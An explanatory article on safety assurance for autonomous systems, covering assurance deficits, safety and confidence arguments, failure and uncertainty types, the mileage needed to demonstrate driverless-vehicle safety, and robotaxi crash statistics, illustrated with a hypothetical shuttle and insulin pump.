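# Assurance deficits in autonomous systems: gaps in safety knowledge and the systematic failures they can cause

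## What does it mean to assure that an autonomous system is safe?

Safety assurance is the part of engineering that establishes justified confidence in the claim that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge about the system or its surroundings that leaves such a claim less than fully supported. Researchers in the United Kingdom introduced the term around 2009 to 2011 while working on safety arguments for software, and engineers now apply it to autonomous systems. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines these as systems that can take decisions free from direct human control. Examples include driverless vehicles and robots that carry parcels around an office.

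In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group had told the forum in March that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service. Manufacturers therefore have to give reasons for believing their systems are safe, and someone has to judge whether those reasons are good.

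An imaginary driverless shuttle can introduce the ideas involved. It carries passengers along one fixed route through a town, from the railway station across a market square to the hospital. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already covers, among other uses, fully automated vehicles like this one, which run on a predefined route with fixed start and end points.

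### Hazard, risk and the conditions of use

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) defines the basic vocabulary that most safety standards share. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. The moving shuttle is a hazard, and a child who steps off the kerb in front of it is in a hazardous situation. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and how likely they are to avoid or limit the harm. Slowing the shuttle from 40 to 25 km/h reduces the severity, because a slower impact causes less injury, and the probability, because the child has more time to jump back.

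Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures of this kind. Because some always remains, the guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. The guide also explains that "safe" properly covers only *recognized* hazards, although many people take it to mean protection from all hazards. If nobody has noticed that the shuttle's doors can trap a walking stick, an honest statement that the shuttle is safe does not cover that hazard.

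For driverless vehicles, lawmakers usually set the tolerable level of risk by comparison with human drivers. Under the European regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Under the UN rules, performance should match or exceed that of a competent human driver. These standards differ because ordinary traffic includes tired and distracted drivers, whom few people would consider competent. Hawkins and colleagues caution that a direct comparison may not be an effective test, since people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from its conventional equivalent. Their method relies on a definition of "sufficiently safe" that is set elsewhere.

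Any such judgement holds only for certain conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed it, including limits of place, weather and time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. The shuttle's domain might be its one route, in daylight, without snow or fog, at up to 25 km/h. Each restriction reduces the number of situations that the shuttle must handle and its makers must analyse.

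The description of the domain has to be detailed enough to include whatever matters for safety. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus in pedestrian areas. A description that lists only "people" may miss differences between children and adults that affect safety, so it should list them separately. For an office robot, "door" is too coarse, because lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may fail to detect a translucent one. Too much detail is also a problem, because there are soon too many combinations to analyse. The shuttle will still encounter anything the description leaves out, but with no assurance that it will do so safely.

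### The safety case

Engineers set out their grounds for confidence in a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. It has claims, which are statements that could turn out true or false. The argument is the reasoning that connects lower claims to higher ones. Evidence consists of test results, analyses and records from use, and assumptions are whatever the argument takes for granted. A very small case for the shuttle fits into four lines:

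- Claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe on the station–hospital route in daylight, without snow or fog, at up to 25 km/h.
- Argument: the main danger on this route is hitting a pedestrian, and the shuttle reliably stops for pedestrians.
- Evidence: in 1,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians on the route, the shuttle stopped in time every time.
- Assumption: the pedestrians it will meet in service resemble those in the recordings.

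The argument depends mostly on the last line. Suppose the engineers made their recordings on weekday mornings in term time, when the town's children were at school. The evidence would be accurate and the reasoning would look sound, but a reader would learn almost nothing about children from the case.

Real safety cases are far larger. In Hawkins and colleagues' template, the top claim splits into one about operation inside the defined conditions and another about operation outside them, since fog can roll in when the shuttle is halfway across the square. In the first branch, the makers argue that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified, then work down through each level of the design until evidence supports each safety requirement. Small black squares in the diagram mark assurance claim points, where the case needs a further argument for believing a particular element.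 One sits beside the list of hazardous scenarios, where the makers must justify confidence that the list is complete. This is separate from showing that the shuttle copes with the scenarios on it. Many of the template's additions for autonomous systems are confidence arguments like this one, which the guidance links to the importance of managing uncertainty in such systems.

### Being safe and having grounds to believe it

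Hawkins and colleagues use "assure" to mean "ensure and demonstrate", which are two different tasks. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) raises both in its opening question of how one can build a safe driving system and provide sufficient evidence that it is safe. The paper describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road.

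A system's safety doesn't always match the strength of the case for it. The shuttle with the term-time recordings may be dangerous to children and still have a safety case that persuades a busy assessor. A new shuttle with no test records or analysis may be safer than any bus in town, but nobody would have grounds to say so. Testing it for a year without modifying it would change what the engineers know about the shuttle, but not how it behaves.

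An illustrative calculation by Werling and colleagues shows how much the grounds can vary while the vehicle stays the same. A vehicle has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. To estimate each sensor's probability of a miss, the authors in effect add one to the misses and two to the encounters, so that a clean record does not produce an estimate of zero. This gives *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

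*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 91,000. Engineers who treated the vehicle as a sealed box and only counted successful stops would need roughly 100,000 of them, without one failure, to reach the same estimate. Knowing how the vehicle works inside cuts the data requirement by a factor of 100.

This saving depends on the sensors failing independently. The paper assumes this for a first analysis because the three sensors work on different physical principles. But if the third sensor also missed every pedestrian the second missed, perhaps because heavy rain degrades both, the vote would fail at least once in about 500 encounters, some 180 times as often as calculated. Because the formula does not show whether independence holds, a reader has to find the assumption and check what supports it.

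Some researchers treat uncertainty about safety as part of the risk. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) borrows Burton and Herd's term "assurance uncertainty", which means uncertainty about whether a claim has been or will be satisfied, and restates it as a form of residual risk. This suits regulators, who have to decide based on what people know. But it blurs the difference between uncertainty and actual danger, because another month of testing can reduce the uncertainty without making pedestrians any safer, unless somebody acts on the results.

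### Random and systematic failures

How well evidence can support a numerical safety claim depends on the kind of failure. The standard reference is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's basic standard for electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. It classes every failure of a safety-related system as either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the 2010 definitions. A random hardware failure is a "failure, occurring at a random time", that results from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". A systematic failure is a "failure, related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or a similar factor can eliminate that cause.

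When a relay in the shuttle's brake circuit wears out, that is a random hardware failure. Ladkin warns that "random" does not have its usual statistical meaning here and says it means "that your kit breaks." A braking program that discards every stationary object as background clutter produces systematic failures. A new computer running the same program would have the same fault, as would every other shuttle in the fleet.

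The standard accepts that engineers can predict failure rates with reasonable accuracy only for random hardware failures. Parts degrade through many mechanisms at different speeds, and small differences in manufacture spread the failures out over time. Engineers cannot predict when a given relay will fail, but a large stock of relays fails at a steady enough rate that they can count past failures and estimate future ones. They cannot do the same for systematic failures in software, because a thousand copies of a program all have the same design and so are not independent samples. According to the standard, engineers cannot accurately predict the rates of systematic failures because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them.

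Software failures are systematic because software does not wear out. The braking program contained its mistake from the day somebody wrote it, and the standard lists human error in software design and implementation among the causes of systematic failure. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Failures and Failure Classification* that such a mistake does nothing until a triggering condition arrives, then causes the same failure each time until someone corrects it. If the condition occurs at random, one can argue that the failures do too. That argument is sound when the condition is known. With weather records, an engineer who knows that low sun is a problem could estimate how often it will make a particular camera program fail, but nobody has the corresponding figures for an undiscovered fault. Whether failures of learned components can be given probabilities remains in dispute. The 2010 definitions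 still apply, though voting on a third edition, with new terms for classes of software related to artificial intelligence, closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026).

Systematic causes also include mistakes in the safety requirements, so a shuttle can fail even when it meets its specification exactly. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers only departures from a specification that is assumed to be safe. If the specification omits the requirement to slow for potholes, the analysis will omit it too. The European regulation partly closes this gap with a separate category, operational safety, for hazards that arise without any system fault, such as missed detections, fog, shadows, or foreseeable misuse by passengers.

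### Three kinds of uncertainty

The pothole and the term-time recordings illustrate different kinds of uncertainty. Gansch and Adee (2023) distinguish three kinds in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, and the shuttle's route has an example of each.

Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness of a process as a model represents it. For example, a longer record of past crossings will not remove the uncertainty about whether someone will step into the road in the next minute.

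Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that people are aware of. The engineers may not know how often the camera misses a person in a dark coat in the rain, but they know that such a rate exists, and each additional day of testing in the rain makes their estimate more precise.

Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of something relevant, which is therefore missing from the model. Suppose a carnival procession with performers on stilts crosses the square once a year, but the engineers come from another town and don't know about it. Their model doesn't include stilt-walkers, so they can't remove this uncertainty by estimating the model's existing quantities more accurately.

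Gansch and Adee illustrate the scheme with an imaginary universe of two planets. Newton's laws predict the orbits exactly, while a table of past sightings gives only the probability of finding a planet in a given region, so whether the motion counts as random depends partly on the model. If the planets turn out to be lumpy, the Newtonian model becomes inaccurate, and better measurements would improve it. If a third planet appears, both models are incorrect, because they include only two planets. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness, but they concede that the border is blurred. For example, a stilt-walker could count as an unusual pedestrian or as something new, depending on how the engineers defined their categories.

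Opinions differ on how much the sorting matters. Werling and colleagues use only the first two kinds and consider the distinction between them helpful but not crucial, since probability theory can include both in an estimate of risk. Their sensor calculation treats each miss as a chance event, with a rate that is imperfectly known, and accounts for both uncertainties in one formula. Ontological uncertainty does not fit into the formula, because a probability can be assigned only to an event that somebody has thought of. Gansch and Adee keep it separate because it needs different remedies. They think spare sensors and other tolerance built into the vehicle hardly help, since designers can build in only what they know, and they put more trust in monitoring the system in use. They also hold that no one can fully rule out ontological uncertainty for a system in open surroundings, so the safety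 case should include an argument that the system's makers have properly addressed it.

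## What exactly is an assurance deficit?

An assurance deficit always concerns something in a safety case that people want to rely on, such as a claim, an inference, an assumption or a test report. The researchers who developed the term have defined it in at least three ways. The definitions differ on how large a gap must be to count, and on whether it lies in the argument or in engineers' knowledge of the system.

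### How the definition changed

In 2007 the UK Ministry of Defence issued a version of its safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, that specified what contractors had to demonstrate but let them decide how. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues report in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* that projects lacked clear guidance on applying the standard to software. For example, the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter project team struggled to determine whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The ministry asked a research initiative to supply the guidance, and the University of York's *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software* appeared in August 2009.

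According to Menon and colleagues' overview of this guidance, a safety case has an assurance deficit if it does not provide sufficient assurance of its claims. The overview also describes a deficit as "an uncertainty or lack of information which affects assurance". This second definition is broader, because it gives almost every claim a deficit, including well-supported claims that would have none under the first. The rest of the overview follows the broader meaning. It describes deficits as almost inevitable and includes a class of "broadly acceptable" ones, whose effect on the argument is negligible.

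*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines an assurance deficit as "any knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence". Nobody has total confidence in anything important about a complex system, so even a good safety case will have deficits. Safety cases should be compared by how serious their remaining deficits are rather than by how many they list, because a case that lists forty may simply have been written more carefully than one that lists none.

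The third definition comes from the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, *Managing assurance deficits*, which defines deficits as "gaps in the information or knowledge about the system and its behaviour". The guidance equates these gaps with epistemic uncertainty and identifies them as a place where systematic failures may occur. Because this definition focuses on the system rather than the argument, an engineer who reads it will ask what nobody knows about how the shuttle behaves. That is useful, but some deficits fit the definition only indirectly. Suppose the shuttle's testers can't tell whether they ran the braking tests on the current software or last month's version. The 2011 definition treats that doubt about the evidence as a deficit in itself, while the York definition counts it because it leaves the engineers knowing less than they thought about the current software.

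Equating assurance deficits with epistemic uncertainty causes another difficulty. Gansch and Adee's epistemic uncertainty covers only gaps that people are aware of, so the unknown carnival procession would fall outside it. The 2011 definition does cover the procession, because assurance concerns the grounds for confidence, and an unnoticed gap weakens those grounds however confident the engineers feel. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explicitly defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved.

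Other researchers use the term more loosely. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) describes deficits as gaps or doubts in claims, inference rules and evidence. It criticizes researchers for using "doubts", "defeaters" and "uncertainties" for overlapping ideas without categorizing them consistently, and calls for a taxonomy. Until there is one, the 2011 definition has a practical advantage because it comes with a method that ties each deficit to a particular assertion in the safety case.

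### Separating safety from confidence

The method begins by splitting the safety case into two arguments. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues thought that safety case writers were mixing claims about how a system controls its hazards with general reasons for trusting the work. Writers usually included anything that might bear on safety, which covers nearly everything. Arguments grew so long that readers missed the weak points and writers forgot necessary steps. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues note that Charles Haddon-Cave had highlighted many of these problems in his 2009 Nimrod review, which followed the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft.

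Under the new rule, the safety argument contains only claims about the system, its parts and their properties, and each claim must have a direct role in the causal chain leading to a hazard. Reasons for believing the safety argument go into a separate confidence argument. "The brakes stop the shuttle within six metres from 25 km/h" belongs in the safety argument. "The testers calibrated the instrument that measured the distance" belongs in the confidence argument, because calibration does not affect the shuttle's stopping distance.

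The next step is to mark each place where the safety argument asserts something that a sceptic could question. The paper draws its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language with boxes for claims, strategies, evidence and context, and arrows between them. The marks are assurance claim points, which the template for autonomous systems also uses. There are three kinds, and the shuttle's four-line safety case has an example of each:

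- **Inference.** The case moves from "the shuttle reliably stops for pedestrians" to "the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route". Somebody has to justify that step, for instance by showing that no other danger on the route is comparable.
- **Context.** The case assumes that the pedestrians in service will resemble those in the recordings. Somebody has to justify relying on this.
- **Evidence.** The case offers 1,000 recorded stops as enough to support "reliably stops". Somebody has to show that they are enough.

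The inference from supporting claims to a safety conclusion needs its own justification, even when every claim is true. Most reasoning in safety cases is inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but do not guarantee it. An autonomous shuttle, for example, might stop for every pedestrian and still injure a passenger with its doors.

Each item of evidence or context raises the questions of whether it is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, and whether it is appropriate for this use. The term-time recordings could be genuine, complete and carefully labelled, and still show the wrong people. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues think trustworthiness is generally easier to argue than appropriateness, so they require a separate argument for each to make sure authors attend to both. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) adopted assurance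 claim points and distinguishes the two by position, with a mark on a document's box for trustworthiness and a mark on the arrow for appropriateness.

At each marked point, the author writes a confidence argument to persuade a sceptical reader. The author gives grounds for believing the assertion, shows that the deficits have been identified, and argues that those remaining are too small to cause concern. The grounds are usually facts about how the evidence was produced. For the shuttle's recordings, they might be that two people independently checked each video and that a version control system recorded which software was running.

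The paper lists several ways software testing can mislead, which is a useful place to start looking for deficits. The test cases may not capture the whole requirement, or may exercise only part of the program. The oracle, which testers use to determine the correct result, may be wrong. Testers may depart from the procedure or test a different version by mistake, and something may corrupt the results between collection and analysis. An author who has checked for all of these can say more precisely what remains unknown. The paper keeps the reasoning qualitative and leaves numerical confidence to those who think it adds something.

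There is little evidence about how well the method works. Its developers report, from their own preliminary experience, that separation made arguments clearer and shortened the core safety argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* describes the notation's semantics as still largely informal, which leaves room for interpretation. Hawkins returned to the subject in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which identifies three weaknesses in current practice: confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. It proposes applying the existing concepts better, without new notations or tools. Confidence arguments are open to the same weaknesses. For example, a team that writes one after finishing its system has an incentive to list only the deficits it can dismiss.

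### Blind spots and counter-evidence

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues compare deficits to blind spots, areas of the argument where nobody has presented evidence. In their example, a piece of software must always return a value. An infinite loop, in which the program repeats the same instructions forever, would prevent this. Engineers can look for such loops with control-flow analysis, which traces the orders in which a program can execute its instructions. If nobody has done this analysis, the safety case contains no sign of an infinite loop only because nobody has looked for one.

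If the engineers now do the analysis, the result may support the claim or it may reveal a loop. A loop would be counter-evidence, the term Defence Standard 00-56 uses for evidence that, once discovered, could undermine an already accepted argument. The standard requires people to keep challenging the safety case throughout the system's life. The search for counter-evidence could go on indefinitely, because almost any fact might turn out to matter. A list of deficits narrows it to the places where counter-evidence could exist without anyone having seen it. Menon and colleagues point out that counter-evidence can also help in judging deficits. For example, if control-flow analysis found dangerous loops in a similar project, the lack of that analysis in this one is more worrying.

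The method has two tests for deciding whether a remaining deficit is acceptable. One is how likely significant counter-evidence is to exist, which in the example means how likely control-flow analysis would be to detect an infinite loop. An engineer might reasonably judge this very unlikely for forty lines of code that add up some numbers, but should not assume the same of forty thousand lines from several suppliers without checking.

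The other test is how sensitive the whole safety argument is to the deficit. For example, the software might calculate the shuttle's distance from the kerb, while a separate circuit gently stops the vehicle whenever no value arrives for a tenth of a second. An infinite loop would then cause an inconvenient stop in the street, but the claim that the shuttle does not hit people could still hold. Without that circuit, the same missing analysis could undermine the main safety claim.

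The two tests resemble the probability and severity of ordinary risk, except that the damage here is to an argument. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues refer to the risk associated with a deficit and expect experts to judge it. How much a deficit matters depends on the rest of the argument, so a deficit that is negligible in one system may be intolerable in another. Menon and colleagues conclude that people have to judge its impact case by case, so nobody can publish a general list of acceptable deficits.

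The paper is inconsistent about whether a deficit must pass both tests. The text requires authors to show that counter-evidence is unlikely and that sensitivity is low, but the accompanying diagram requires at least one of the two. Under the looser rule, an author could accept a gap that could undermine the whole case just by arguing that counter-evidence is unlikely. That argument is weak because the author is estimating what is in the gap without having investigated it. Sensitivity is usually easier to check because it depends on parts of the argument that a reader can inspect.

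### Why a deficit is neither a fault nor a hazard

The control-flow example also shows how a deficit differs from a fault. A loop in the code would be a fault, while the deficit is that nobody knows whether the code contains one. The engineers have this deficit even if there is no loop. If they analyze the code and find a loop, they have a fault but no longer have that deficit, because they now know that their claim is false. The number of known faults is therefore a poor measure of deficits, and a project's bug list may be empty because nobody has looked for faults.

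A hazard differs from an assurance deficit because it can cause harm however well people understand it. A moving shuttle could injure someone even if its engineers knew everything about it. The assurance deficit may be that, in practice, they don't know how often it would hurt someone or whether their safeguards work.

Deficits also depend on what people claim. If the shuttle's operator claims that it is safe day and night, the lack of night-time tests is a deficit. If the operator withdraws the night-time claim and runs the shuttle only by day, the deficit disappears from the safety case, although the vehicle is the same and nobody has learned anything about how it behaves in the dark.

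### The insulin pump

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues illustrate the whole method with a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The safety argument supports this claim hazard by hazard, covering blood sugar that is too low or too high, electric shock, infection, and allergic reactions to the pump's materials. It relies on four items of context: the pump's design documentation, the list of credible hazards, a description of the patients and where they will use the pump, and definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". Each item has an assurance claim point, and so does the inference that the pump is safe because each hazard has been dealt with. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues consider this inference simple to defend because arguing hazard by hazard is a widely accepted strategy.

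This strategy makes the whole safety argument depend on the hazard list. If the list had omitted allergic reactions, the diagram would have one branch fewer but would still look complete, and all the other branches might have excellent evidence. The paper warns that an omission might invalidate the safety claim but does not work out the confidence argument for the list. Applying its two tests shows how hard that argument would be to write. Sensitivity cannot be low, given this dependence on the list, so the author would have to show that another serious hazard is unlikely to exist, perhaps by drawing on accident records from earlier pumps and on reviewers who had not seen the list beforehand.

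The paper examines the design documentation in more detail. If the documented design does not match the real pump, an argument about that design may not apply to the pump. Two of the deficits concern the document's trustworthiness, since the word processor might have corrupted it or someone might have supplied the wrong version. Even a small corruption, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose limit, would matter a great deal. The paper considers counter-evidence unlikely because no one has reported deficiencies of this kind in the word processor. It considers sensitivity low because the engineers also test and analyse the pump as built, which should reveal any mismatch. It does not develop the question of the wrong version.

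The argument about sensitivity is sound only if the testers learn what the pump should do from a source other than the document. If a programmer copies a corrupted dose limit into the software, and a tester copies the same limit into the expected results, the pump will pass.

A further deficit concerns appropriateness. The document may describe the pump accurately as it left the factory, but a patient may since have altered it. The paper's answer is that people generally consider this group of patients responsible, that there are no reports of tampering, and that the pump's consistency and reasonableness checks would, with high probability, detect tampering and sound an alarm. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because a patient who is pleased with an alteration has little reason to report it. The checks are better evidence, but someone would have to demonstrate the "high probability"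 and consider alterations that disable the checks themselves. The example is only meant to show the form of the argument, and an assessor of a real pump would ask for more.

One level down, the argument deals with the danger of too much insulin. The pump can deliver insulin as a steady background flow, as a dose for a meal or a correction, or while someone primes the pump before use. The argument divides the doses for meals and corrections into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. By logic alone, this division appears to cover every such dose. But some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, which an attacker could use to send a command. If the definitions do not make clear whether the resulting dose counts as commanded, the engineers working on each half may assume that the other half covers it. The deficit comes from an unclear definition, and more testing of either half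 would not necessarily expose it.

### When several arguments share one deficit

Safety engineers often support an important claim with more than one line of argument, so that the claim still has support if one of them fails. For example, the shuttle's makers might use simulations, test-track trials and street recordings to show that it detects pedestrians. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend checking whether such lines of argument share an underlying deficit, which they compare to a common mode of failure. If the engineers planned all three from one list of pedestrian types that leaves out people on crutches, the results may agree perfectly without showing whether the shuttle detects people on crutches. As with the sensors in heavy rain, agreement is much weaker evidence when one cause can produce errors in several sources at once.

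The sensitivity test can hide this problem. An author writing about the simulations may call a gap in them tolerable because the track trials would reveal any error. An author writing about the track trials may rely on the simulations in the same way. Each statement looks reasonable at its own assurance claim point, but if both gaps come from the same list, neither method can make up for the other. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues therefore want authors to justify any such compensation in the overall confidence argument, where a reader can compare the lines of argument.

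### Does a confidence argument need a confidence argument?

A confidence argument also consists of claims, inferences and evidence, which a sceptic can question too. If a calibration certificate is a reason to believe the braking tests, there ought to be a reason to believe the certificate, and then a reason to believe that reason. The claim that the author has identified all the deficits is especially open to doubt, because it is a claim of completeness and, like the claim about the hazard list, can have deficits of its own.

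Philosophers have discussed a related regress since Lewis Carroll described one in 1895. Plumer (2018), in *Informal Logic's Infinite Regress*, illustrates it with a geometric argument. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and *a* and *b* are both equal to *c* (B), so *a* equals *b* (Z). A sceptic who accepts A and B can still ask for a further premise, C, which states that if A and B are true then Z is true. Once C is added, the sceptic can ask for D, which states that if A, B and C are true then Z is true. The sceptic can keep asking for premises in this way and never has to accept Z.

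According to Plumer, the philosophers Leo and Louis Groarke hold that every theory of informal argument faces a regress problem that only an appeal to usefulness can end. Plumer disagrees, and thinks the problem comes from confusing a standard for judging arguments with the content of an argument. Someone who argues from A and B to Z simply draws the conclusion, and whoever evaluates the argument judges whether the premises support it. Adding "these premises are sufficient" as another premise explains nothing.

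The 2011 method fits part of this advice, since it takes claims about the quality of the safety argument out of that argument. But it moves them into another argument, where they rest on premises that could be false. Unlike Carroll's sceptic, an assessor who suspects that nobody calibrated the instrument does not already accept the premises, and Plumer's reply gives that assessor no reason to. For whatever remains of the regress, Plumer turns to epistemic infinitism, the view that an endless chain of reasons can justify a belief, but this is little help to an engineer who has to finish a safety case.

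Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues stop the regress on practical grounds, much as the Groarkes would expect. They say the writer of a safety case should keep breaking down the grounds until no reasonable observer would deny that the cited item offers positive evidence. This is a low threshold, because an observer can accept a certificate as evidence without agreeing that it is enough. The writer then lists any remaining doubt as a deficit and has to argue that it is acceptable. For large safety cases, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues concede that writing a confidence argument for every assertion may be impractical, and they suggest prioritizing the assertions that matter most for reducing risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, take a similar approach to defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt. They accept that engineers cannot resolve all of them,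 and they assess the likelihood and consequences of those that remain.

The regress does not defeat the 2011 definition, which assumes that nobody will have complete confidence. A further layer of argument is still worth adding if it brings in something new, such as a certificate from a laboratory independent of the shuttle's makers. If the same team writes the extra layer from the same assumptions, it will probably have the same deficits as the layer below. The stopping rule does not specify who counts as a reasonable observer, and the engineers who built the shuttle may be satisfied well before the assessor who has to approve it.

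## Why can knowledge of an autonomous system never be complete?

Four arguments support the view that nobody can be completely confident in a safety claim about an autonomous system. First, the worst accidents are so rare that engineers cannot drive far enough to measure their rate before a vehicle enters service. Second, events that nobody listed in advance keep happening on public roads. Third, people cannot write down everything they want a vehicle to do. Fourth, every test relies on a theory about which differences between the test and the real world matter. Each argument has a serious reply, and the reply to the first, statistical argument is much stronger than it was ten years ago because robotaxi fleets have grown.

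### How far must a vehicle drive?

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability *r* of a fatal failure in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very nearly e⁻ʳⁿ. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below *r* must drive so far that a vehicle with a rate of exactly *r* would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e⁻ʳⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

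*n* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*.

To show that an event happens less than once in a million miles, a vehicle has to drive about three million miles without it happening.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to road deaths in the United States, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred vehicles, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had driven roughly 1.3 million miles at the time. More frequent outcomes require far fewer miles. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

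The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person dies, even through another driver's fault, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, and not just show that it is below a limit, engineers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The estimate also gets harder as vehicles become safer, because there are fewer deaths to count.

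Aviation sets a much stricter target. US guidance suggests a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. By the same formula, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait 1,141,550 years on average for the first failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) address the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

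Testing takes too long even if engineers fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. After testers had removed one bug from a program, it still failed on 98% of inputs, but after six it failed on less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but the remaining faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps only with systems that seldom have to act. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, they need 16 days, but a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second.

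Regulators nevertheless certify airliners, and airliners are very safe. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, explains how certification can be reasonable. The regulator initially needs enough confidence only for an aircraft type's first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying, and can then use those months as evidence for the next six. The initial confidence comes from judging, by the quality of the engineering, that the design probably has no dangerous fault. Engineers can use Bayesian methods to combine this judgement with operating experience. Rushby also cites a statistical model by Bishop, whose *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* addresses the same difficulty. In the model, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs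 are imperfect.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody may use a system until testing alone has shown it to be safe. But it doesn't supply the knowledge that is missing at the start. The first passengers travel when there is the least evidence about the system's safety, and if a fault appears, it may injure one of them.

### What the robotaxi record establishes

Driverless taxis have now covered distances that looked out of reach in 2016. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact* data (2026), its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had three crashes of the more serious kind, and human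 drivers would have had about 58. Luck cannot plausibly explain this difference, because three crashes in this distance make a true rate above about 0.03 per million miles unlikely, and the human benchmark is 0.21.

Published research supports this. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compared rates for eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This later paper covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the US regulator. It compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't depend on mileage figures but can't measure crash rates. Its results agree with the pattern in the Waymo study.

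*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Waymo produced or took part in much of this research, but it has to report the underlying crashes to the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. The comparison has known weaknesses. Police records miss many crashes between human drivers. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for all injuries but not in those for serious injuries, which probably makes the human record on serious injuries look better than it is. Mileage data for human drivers give only annual averages, so the benchmark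 accounts for where the taxis drive but not for the time of day. Neither weakness seems large enough to explain reductions of 80% or more. There is strong evidence that these vehicles injure fewer people than the average driver on the roads where they operate.

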